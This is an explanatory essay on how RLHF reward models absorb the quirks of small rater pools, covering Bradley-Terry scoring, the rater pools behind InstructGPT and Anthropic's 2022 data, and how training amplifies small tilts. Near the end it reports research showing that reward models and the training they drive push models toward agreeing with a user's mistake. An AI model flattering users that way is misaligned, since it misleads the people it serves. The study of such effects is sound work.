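# Reward models that learn the quirks of a small pool of raters

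## How raters' choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story engaging. They pay people, called raters, to compare answers. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, to the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, and developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. A reward model's pool is all the raters whose choices were used to fit it.

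Every rater has habits, such as preferring long answers or distrusting exclamation marks. When the pool is small, or a few people do most of the rating, the reward model may learn those habits along with the judgments most people would agree with. A model trained with that reward model will then follow the habits in conversations with people who don't share them.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is three plain sentences, and answer B gives the same advice in ten bullet points under headings. A rater picks B. Developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers, and collect tens of thousands of such records.

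Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, traces the rule that turns these records into scores to Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model ties the chance of each choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions.

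The training loss for one record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 0.4 and answer B at 1.4. The formula puts the chance that a rater picks B at 73%. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.31. If the rater picks A, it is −ln 0.269, or 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, and each vote pushes on the score gap in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that choice. A vote for B widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a vote for A narrows it with a push of 0.73, so the two balance when about 73 votes in 100 go to B. The score gap therefore comes to reflect the share of votes, and if nine raters in ten liked the bullet points, it would settle near 2.2.

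In real data, a pair of answers often gets only one vote, so the reward model has to generalize from features that many answers share, such as length, headings or an apologetic tone. If a pool of raters prefers bullet points, the model will therefore score bulleted answers higher on every subject. The formula also has no term for who made each choice, so two votes from one rater count the same as two votes from different raters. Lambert includes the rater's psychology and culture, and even the interface, among the things that the single number compresses.

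In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether a score gap predicts a vote share. They grouped pairs of answers by score gap and compared the reward model's accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry curve. A reward model trained only on choices about helpfulness followed the curve closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The researchers caution that the scores predict what users will prefer only if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

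*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and the clearest example of the whole sequence. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted the reward model to the rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person's single reading. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled such pairs together and treated each as separate evidence, so they kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses.

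In the last step the model wrote answers to other prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores. The quantity it maximized was, leaving aside an extra term for preserving general language skills,

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ the probability that the model gave to it before this step. The second part is a charge for drifting away from the starting point, which OpenAI set low, at β = 0.02. The step covered 256,000 answers and used no human labels at all. Whatever the reward model had learned from 33,000 prompts stood in for the raters throughout.

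Training a language model hard against a reward model also exposes the reward model's errors. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one while checking its answers with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. This test detects errors that depend on how the comparisons happened to be split. Since both halves came from the same pool of raters, both reward models would learn any habit common to the pool, and the test would not detect it.

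Ouyang and colleagues suspect that one such habit, hedging, reached InstructGPT. The model answered that nobody could accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they think the raters may have rewarded hedging in general. They did not test this. If they are right, the habit began with the developer's instructions and reached the model through the raters.

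### The pools of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the pool small because that made close communication easier. OpenAI chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%, so the pool leaned towards people who judged as the researchers did. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

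To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Where labels overlapped, contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The InstructGPT paper doesn't report how many labels each contractor produced, so readers cannot tell whether the 40 contractors shared the work evenly or a handful did most of it. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had.

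Anthropic's paper gives more detail about who did the work. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to converse with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations and kept the workers whose conversations they judged sophisticated and varied. The resulting "select" group had around 30 people, about half from Upwork and the rest from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task and usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, while the Upwork workers were paid hourly and supplied the rest.

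The resulting data held about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for light quality control, but 20 people is a small crowd. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The two agreement figures don't show that OpenAI's raters were better, because OpenAI had screened for agreement and Anthropic had not, and because the 63% compares workers with researchers instead of with each other.

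### Gathering labels in 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish less about their pools. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that workers on data platforms still help through "preference selection", but its passage on them doesn't give their number or backgrounds. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, a developer buying this data signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on long written instructions, and receives weekly batches, for instance over six weeks for around $500,000. Buyers tend to throw out a good part of the early batches while the two sides settle what they want. Some companies also collect choices from their own users by showing them two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button.

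*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the best public description of a recent rater pool. It reports more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions and about 40,000 comparisons, each judged independently by three to five raters. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding questions, and a second vendor, Translated, those for other languages. Raters on science questions needed a relevant degree, and those on code needed work experience. This pool is far larger than one of 40 contractors, but its size doesn't show how evenly the labeling was divided among the raters.

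Other datasets lie in between. MultiPref has 227 raters and four labels on every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Before fitting a reward model on it, *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four labels for each pair at random, to imitate typical RLHF data.

AI judges, meaning language models that score or compare answers in place of human raters, do a growing share of the labelling. The simplest arrangement is to ask a strong model which answer is better. AI judges have preferences of their own, too. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which rated answers for two well-known 2023 datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. In mixed schemes, such as the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trusted human labels guide a language model that then labels far more pairs than people could,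 so a few raters can influence many labels they didn't write.

NVIDIA trains AI judges on human choices. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned from the HelpSteer3 labels, public votes on Arena (a website where visitors compare the answers of two models) and synthetic safety data. Its training reward depended on how closely it matched the recorded preferences and helpfulness scores. The paper cites evidence that such judges generalize better than plain Bradley–Terry reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using a similar judge, shaped by human labels, in place of human raters. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the judge reasons through their strengths and weaknesses, scores each answer and ranks the two.

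Much of current training needs no preference data. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, or that a grader assigns from a rubric (a written list of criteria), is now a standard stage. But rubrics still involve taste. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the criteria for the Chinese model GLM-5 include expressiveness and creativity, and that developers only partly document such practices. Lambert says it is unknown how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

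### Kinds of rater effect

A rater effect is the part of a mark that comes from who gave it and not from the item marked. It takes several forms, all familiar outside AI:

- Severity is a constant tendency to mark low or high. One driving examiner fails more learners than her colleague does on the same route, whoever is at the wheel.
- Scale use is how far someone spreads marks for the same difference in quality. One diner gives every restaurant three or four stars; his friend, who eats at the same places and ranks them the same way, uses one and five.
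- Affinity is an extra liking for items with a certain feature. A teacher who loves neat handwriting gives tidy essays a few more points than their arguments deserve.
- Inconsistency means giving different marks to the same thing on different occasions. A cook tastes one pot of soup twice and finds it bland only the first time.
- An order effect appears when the mark depends on an item's place in a sequence or on the page. The fourth job candidate seems brilliant because the third was dreadful.
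- Strategic marking is choosing a mark for its consequences. A father on the jury of a school baking contest gives the best rival cake a 4 so that his daughter's will win.

Preference data show traces of most of these, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Bai and colleagues report a clear case of affinity, in which workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The links presumably looked like evidence, and few workers clicked them.

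Differences in how raters use a grading scale may explain a pattern in HelpSteer3, where raters chose among six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Labels from Scale AI's raters were concentrated at "better" in each direction, while labels from Translated's raters clustered in the middle. Wang and colleagues think that one vendor may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. But the vendors also worked on different questions, and Translated's multilingual questions may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. Telling these explanations apart would require both vendors' raters to grade the same questions.

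How a rater uses the preference scale can affect the reward model even when developers reduce each verdict to a win or loss, as they usually do. Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, so a worker who habitually pressed the middle buttons had less influence on the reward model than one with the same opinions who pressed the outer buttons more often.

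The average preference in HelpSteer3 is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the pool as a whole hardly favoured the first answer or the second. Individual raters could still show order effects, because opposite biases would cancel out in the average.

Pay can give raters a motive to mark strategically. Bai and colleagues describe the usual way of checking raters, in which researchers label a small set of examples themselves and raters have an incentive to match those labels or those of more experienced colleagues. A rater checked this way does well by guessing what the checker will say. Anthropic found the method hard to apply to open-ended conversation and did not use it.

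### Quirks and differences in values

Some differences between raters are plainly unwanted. A preference for whichever answer appears on the left is a quirk, because the rater would disown it if someone pointed it out. Other differences remain after raters reflect on them. For example, when judging an answer about assisted dying, one rater may want the model to lay out the arguments while another wants it to suggest talking to a doctor. Neither rater is mistaken, so a developer who "corrects" one of them is taking a side.

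Quirks and values look alike in the data because both make a choice depend on who made it. Asking the same raters again would expose inconsistency, but it would not separate a stable fondness for bullet points from a stable moral view, since both would recur. The content of a preference doesn't always settle the question either. A long answer can seem padded to someone reading on a phone and thorough to a student. Lambert lists two related questions as open in the field: whether disagreement is noise or signal, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

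Developers must also decide how to handle disagreement among raters. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best on each item, and dropped the item if those three differed by more than two grades. They attributed such disagreement to "overly subjective" questions or to raters overlooking something important. The filter can therefore remove minority views on questions of values as well as raters' mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's high agreement score (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) is partly due to this filter. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much the 6,400 raters agreed before filtering.

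Ouyang and colleagues wrote that fitting a model to the average rater may be undesirable, and that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight on text that mainly affects that group. They doubted that any single model could suit everyone and suggested models that adapt to different groups, but acknowledged that someone would still have to choose the groups. They claimed only to have aligned their model with a particular set of raters, who were paid and followed OpenAI's instructions.

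*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. On some pairs, the raters split almost evenly across the options. Ordinary datasets have about three labels per item, which is often too few to reveal such a split. If opinion on two answers is evenly divided, three raters will still all agree one time in four. The 25 labels show that the split exists, but not whether taste, carelessness or principle produced it.

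To decide whether a reward model's preference is a quirk, it is probably most useful to ask whether the people who will use the finished model would want it to have that preference. The answer depends on who the users are, which is one reason people who accept the same data still disagree about which preferences are quirks.

### Why look at judged contests

Judges in sport, music and wine have the same weaknesses as raters, but their work is far easier to inspect. In figure skating or diving, the organizers can publish every mark beside the judge's name, and a whole panel marks the same performance. This is called a crossed design, and it lets us tell a harsh judge from a weak dive. If one judge marks diver after diver half a point below the rest of the panel, the difference comes from the judge. When each comparison has only one anonymous label, nobody can separate a rater's habits from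 the quality of the answers in this way. The analogy is limited because a diving judge gives a number on a fixed scale, while a rater usually picks one of two answers, and a habit that distorts numbers may not necessarily distort a choice.

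## Which rater effects survive pooling: the algebra

A habit that distorts marks can drop out of a choice if it raises or lowers both answers by the same amount. To see which habits drop out, write rater j's liking for answer A as

Uⱼ(A) = aⱼ·q(A) + sⱼ + cⱼ·f(A) + noise

Here q(A) is the answer's quality, meaning whatever the raters agree on, and f(A) is how much of some feature, such as length, the answer has. Both are in standard deviations, so if the feature is length, f = 1 means one standard deviation longer than the average answer. The slope aⱼ is how strongly rater j responds to quality, sⱼ is the rater's severity (negative for a harsh rater), and cⱼ is the rater's affinity for the feature. The noise differs from one reading to the next. The equation has no term for order effects or strategic marking.

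### Severity cancels within a pair

A rater picks A over B when A's liking is higher, so only the difference matters:

Uⱼ(A) − Uⱼ(B) = aⱼ·[q(A) − q(B)] + cⱼ·[f(A) − f(B)] + noise

When one rater judges both A and B, the rater's severity is the same in both likings, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If rater j scored A and a different rater k scored B, the difference would still contain sⱼ − sₖ.

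Suppose answer A deserves 7 out of 10 and answer B deserves 6. A harsh rater takes two points off every score and a generous one adds a point. If either rater scored both answers, A would come out one point ahead. But if the harsh rater scores only A and the generous rater scores only B, A gets 5 and B gets 7. Severity is therefore mostly harmless in side-by-side comparisons, but it can seriously distort thumbs-up clicks and scores out of 100, where different people often rate different answers.

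British exam boards have relied on this cancellation since the 1990s to check that a grade means the same at every board. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes an older method in which examiners kept their own board's standard in mind and judged each script as above, at or below it, so an examiner's severity affected the result. Under the newer method, they read two scripts and chose the better one. Bramley credits Andrich (1978) with the proof that severity then cancels. Examiners in the newer studies also could not declare ties, because examiners had differed in how wide a range they counted as "the same standard".

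Examiners still have to share an idea of what makes a script good. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and obtained a ranking with a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A preference for neat layout would also have raised that figure if all 23 had shared it.

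Comparison doesn't remove an examiner's favouritism towards their own board either. In the equation the board is a feature and the favouritism is an affinity, which cancels only if both scripts come from the same board. Bramley reports that most studies avoided the problem by not giving examiners their own board's scripts.

For the same reason, a rater's distaste for a whole subject cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that comparing answers to different prompts can improve reward models. The distaste would not cancel in such pairs, because a rater bored by tax questions would lean towards whichever answer was about something else.

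### The average slope and the average affinity

In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's true score and picks the answer with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases is drawn independently for each comparison from a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails). An affinity violates this condition, because a rater who likes long answers is biased toward the longer one every time.

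Suppose instead that only the noise is logistic, so that each rater taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model with a personal slope and affinity. Write Δq and Δf for the differences between A and B in quality and in the feature. Rater j then picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = aⱼ·Δq + cⱼ·Δf

For small x this is close to the straight line 1/2 + x/4. Let wⱼ be the share of all labels that comes from rater j. Averaging the lines over all the labels gives the pooled vote share, and the score gap that reproduces it is

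r(A) − r(B) ≈ (Σwⱼaⱼ)·Δq + (Σwⱼcⱼ)·Δf

where Σ means adding up over the raters. So to a first approximation the reward model learns the label-weighted average slope and the label-weighted average affinity. The second average is the pool's tilt, the bonus that the reward model gives for each extra unit of the feature.

Raters with steep slopes count for more in both sums. For example, suppose two raters supply equal numbers of labels. One has a slope of 2 and values a unit of bullet points as much as half a unit of quality. The other has a slope of 0.5 and dislikes a unit of bullet points as much as losing half a unit of quality. Their affinities are 1 and −0.25. The average slope is 1.25 and the average affinity is 0.375, so the reward model scores a unit of bullet points the same as 0.3 units of quality, whereas an even compromise would ignore bullet points.

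We can estimate a rater's slope from choices only relative to the rater's noise, because doubling every liking, noise included, would leave the choices unchanged. The extra weight therefore goes to consistent raters, not to those who merely like the ends of a scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistent people were in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and found a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad raters. If that is typical, dropping a few careless raters would still leave the weights uneven.

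*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses a form of per-rater shrinkage that gives each rater a slope and an offset for scores out of 100. Raj proves that this cannot change which of two answers the model ranks higher for that rater, as long as the slope is positive. Across 1,394 people, accuracy on pairs of answers was 68.34% whether the model used personal slopes and offsets or a single slope and offset shared by everyone.

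The averaging above assumes that developers assign pairs to raters at random. If one rater labels all the medical questions, the reward model can learn that rater's tastes and apply them only to medical answers, because no other rater's labels on those questions average them out.

### Pooling as a vote

The straight line fails when some raters feel strongly, because the probability of choosing an answer can't exceed 100%. Suppose nine raters mildly dislike a feature, with an affinity of −0.3, and a tenth strongly likes it, with an affinity of 5. The average is +0.23. If all ten compare two equally good answers, one of which has an extra unit of the feature, the nine pick that answer 43% of the time and the tenth picks it 99% of the time, for 48% overall. The reward model learns a slight penalty for the feature, although the average affinity is positive.

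Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, including who made the choice. In their model, each person has a utility for every answer and, given two answers, picks the one with the higher utility. They prove that with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally common, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count (named after a voting rule), which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer.

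Suppose five raters rank three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B on top, although a majority prefers A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among the defects that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. The result also depends on which answers the developer included, since A would win without C. Raters can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters ranked B last, A would win.

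Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile, where the percentile is its place in one person's ranking of all the answers. A rater's severity doesn't affect the percentile. Neither does slope, if the rater's whole scale stretches together, because these imaginary people have no noise. But the percentile also doesn't reflect how much a person cares, which is why strong feelings count for so little.

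Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose users can say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Showing the information raises average utility by 3.2, but users prefer leaving it out by four to one, so the reward model scores showing it 1.39 points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that average utility is always the better guide, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

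The ranking by votes matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent from answer to answer and have the same distribution for each. Much ordinary noise meets this condition, but an affinity generally violates it, because someone who loves bullet points deviates in the same direction on all bulleted answers. The researchers also prove that any algorithm that uses only anonymous comparisons will get the average-utility ranking wrong for some population, even with unlimited data.

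They also tested pooling on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where the hidden context is which of the two qualities raters were instructed to judge. On prompts written to trick a model into giving dangerous help, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the dangerous answer higher 3.7% of the time. One trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. The figure fell to 13.4% when they trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the spread. The increase from 3.7% to 25.1% is a real effect of pooling, but the two sets of instructions differ more sharply than most pairs of raters do.

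The theorem assumes a separate score for every answer. Real reward models apply what they learn about one answer to others through shared features, and developers keep collecting data as the language model changes, so these models match voting only loosely. The straight-line approximation still works well enough when affinities are modest, as they are in the calculations below.

### The effective number of raters

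Suppose a developer recruits raters independently from a large population whose affinities for some feature have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The pool's tilt is Σwⱼcⱼ. Its expected value is μ, because the label shares add up to 1. Each rater contributes a variance of wⱼ²σ², and variances of independent quantities add, so

variance of the tilt = σ²·Σwⱼ²

If N raters supply equal shares, each wⱼ is 1/N and the variance is σ²/N. An unequal pool therefore has the same variance as an equal pool of

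effective number of raters = 1 / Σwⱼ²

If five of 40 raters supply 12% of the labels each and the other 35 split the remaining 40% equally, the sum of squared shares is 5 × 0.12² + 0.4²/35 = 0.0766, and the effective number of raters is about 13. An assumed affinity spread of σ = 0.5 means that, if the average rater were indifferent to length, a rater one standard deviation above average would choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time when they differed by one unit of length. With that spread, the pool's tilt has a standard deviation of 0.138, compared with 0.079 if all 40 raters had supplied equal shares.

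The five busy raters account for 94% of the variance. Hiring 100 more people to share the same 40% of the labels would raise the effective number of raters only from 13.1 to 13.7. Reducing the five raters' share of the labels would raise it far more.

More labels per rater don't help either. If everyone labels twice as many pairs, the shares stay the same, and so does σ²Σwⱼ². The extra labels reduce only a separate error, which comes from the noise in individual choices. With T labels on closely matched pairs that differ by one unit of the feature, that error adds a variance of about 4/T. Going from 1,000 labels to a million lowers the total standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.138. Further labels would barely lower it, because the reward model has already learned the tastes of these 40 people very accurately.

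About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data. If they had split that work evenly, their shares would add 0.8²/20 = 0.032 to the sum of squares, and any uneven split would add more. The effective number of raters was therefore at most about 31, however many others took part.

All this concerns chance differences between pools. If the whole population of available raters has a taste that users lack, μ itself is biased, and adding raters won't fix it. For example, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers to which an untuned language model gives high probability, even over equally correct alternatives. The paper notes that biases of this kind persist as preference data grow. The average can also shift if raters' share of the labels correlates with their taste, for instance if pay per task attracts fast readers who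 like short answers and supply most of the labels.

Raters may influence one another too, or work under the same conditions. If the affinities of any two raters have a correlation ρ, the variance becomes

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)·Σwⱼ²]

With ρ = 0.1, the effective number in the example falls from 13 to 6, and it cannot exceed 10 however large the pool is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest strain at work as a source of such correlation. A bad mood that lowers every score cancels within a pair, but a mood that makes raters prefer soothing answers does not, and colleagues under the same pressure may share it. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan to test it, but reports no measured effect. I know of no published estimate of ρ for a commercial pool.

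### More raters or more labels

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a more general result about raters and labels. They draw m raters at random and have each label n pairs. They then ask how far a model's average loss on those labels can be from its average loss over everyone. With probability 1 − δ, and with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

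(1/3m)·[ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(within/n + between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here "within" is the average variance of the loss among one person's labels, and "between" is the variance of people's average losses. More labels per rater shrink only the within term, so as n grows with m fixed, the bound levels off above zero, as the variance of the tilt did. The bound goes to zero as m grows, at a rate of 1/√m.

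For example, if δ = 0.05 and the variances are 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them, the bound is 0.084 for 40 raters with 1,000 labels each and 0.003 for 40,000 raters with one label each. Barreto and colleagues conclude that one label per rater is the best use of a fixed budget, though they grant that it may not be feasible. Another drawback, which the bound leaves out, is that nobody could estimate any rater's habits from a single label.

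Their proposed remedy is a reward model that learns a set of shared features φ and gives each person h a list of weights on them:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

This extends the affinity term to many features at once. For a new user, the model keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights to a few of that user's choices. The researchers tested it on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten choices from each of 500 new simulated people, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled model to each person did no better than leaving that model unchanged, apparently because pooling had lost the information that personalization needed.

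The simulated people chose without noise, and their likes were independent, unlike real tastes. In a second test, existing reward models trained on human choices stood in for people, and the features model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. This is some evidence about groups of real raters, but not about individuals.

*PrefMoE* (2026) found that, on simulated control tasks with the total number of comparisons fixed, pooled models got worse as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the ten had fairly similar preferences and the hundred did not, so the experiment mostly shows that one score fits a varied group badly. A larger sample from the same population gives a better estimate of its average, though that average may still suit few of its members.

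### What training does to a small tilt

A tilt of 0.138 is hard to notice in the votes, because it splits them only about 53 to 47 between two equally good answers that differ by one unit of length. Training a language model against the reward model can make the tilt far more visible.

InstructGPT's training set the score against a charge, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, which reweights the starting model's answers:

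π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the feature f has a normal distribution among the starting model's answers to a prompt, and is independent of quality. Write t for the tilt. The part of the formula that involves f is then

e^(−f²/2)·e^(t·f/β) = constant · e^(−(f − t/β)²/2)

This is the same bell curve shifted by t/β. With t = 0.138 and β = 0.1, the average answer moves by 1.38 standard deviations, which makes it longer than about 92% of the answers the model used to write. Chance determines whether answers get longer or shorter, and the table gives the typical size of the shift for several pools, all with σ = 0.5.

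| Pool | Effective number | Typical tilt | Typical shift at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, equal shares | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 40 raters, equal shares | 40 | 0.079 | 0.79 |
| 40 raters, five doing 60% of the work | 13 | 0.138 | 1.38 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters | 6 | 0.205 | 2.05 |

Quality follows the same rule. With an average slope of 1 it would rise by ten standard deviations, so training doesn't favour the quirk over quality as long as both can keep rising. In practice quality can reach its limit first, since an answer to an arithmetic question can keep getting longer after it is fully correct.

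The result depends on the units of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The figure of 1.38 holds for scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a developer who rescales them before training will get a different shift from the same β.

Independence from quality is the assumption most likely to fail. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in any behavior depends on its covariance with e^(r/β) across the starting model's answers. Under weak optimization, the change is close to the behavior's covariance with the reward, divided by β. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.2 and an average slope of 1, then length rises by (0.2 + 0.138)/0.1, or 3.4 standard deviations, and most of the rise comes from that correlation rather than from the raters' quirk. With a correlation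 of −0.2, length falls despite the tilt.

The normal curve is also a poor approximation at the extremes. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, the same tilt would shift length by 6.9 standard deviations. The starting model would write an answer that long less than once in a hundred billion tries, and real training stops well short of such a solution.

Some features are either present or absent, such as a particular word. If the reward model gives a bonus of 0.138 for the word, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of using it by e^1.38, or about four. A word that appeared in half of all answers would then appear in 80% of them, and a word that appeared in 1% would appear in just under 4%. Rare habits stay fairly rare unless the bonus is large. The starting model's own habits carry over in the same way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the starting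 model gives one of two answers 99% of the time, training with a drift penalty can leave the other with almost no probability, even when a good share of raters prefer it.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, only the top-scored answer survives. Even a tiny tilt in the scores would then decide every choice between equally good answers. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, in measurements, models' answers can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

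Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. This shifts the feature much less. With 16 samples, an average slope of 1 and a tilt of 0.138, the shift is about 0.24 standard deviations.

Shapira and colleagues used this kind of selection to test whether a tilt predicts the direction of change. Their feature was agreement with a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting from larger samples made the chosen answers more likely to endorse the mistake on those prompts and less likely to on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but the researchers didn't test the size of the shift or trace the tilt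 to particular raters. They suspect that raters reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022, because they may share the mistake in it.

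## Repeated judging of the same wine, grant application or answer

Extra labels reduce noise but not the effect of raters' personal tastes, so a developer needs to know which is the bigger problem in a given pool. Measuring the two separately requires people to judge the same thing more than once. Competitions and funding agencies have done this for decades.

When one judge unknowingly marks the same wine twice, the agreement between the two marks shows the judge's reliability. When two judges mark the same wine, the agreement between them shows their consensus. Suppose the variance in the marks has three sources: quality that all the judges recognize (Q), each judge's own lasting tastes (T), and noise (E). The correlations are then

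reliability = (Q + T) / (Q + T + E)

consensus = Q / (Q + T + E)

A judge's severity doesn't affect these correlations, because they stay the same if two points are taken off all of that judge's marks. If reliability is 0.6 and consensus is 0.35, 35% of the variance comes from quality the judges agree on, 25% from personal taste and 40% from noise. Judges with firm but unrelated tastes would have high reliability and no consensus.

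### Three glasses from one bottle

The best-known repetition test took place at the California State Fair's wine competition. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports results from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges tested each year. Each panel of four judges received a flight (a series of glasses) of 30 wines. Three glasses poured from the same bottle were hidden in the flight.

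About a tenth of the judges kept their marks for the same wine within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine marks ranging from bronze to gold. Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on every panel and concluded that only about half gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. In *Observations on Wine Judging*, Pucilowski (2019), who ran the competition for 26 years, suggests this is because faults are much easier to find than merits. Every year he told his judges that the hardest thing for them to do was give a gold. The scale may also contribute, since a wine that gets no medal can't drop any further, while a silver can move either way.

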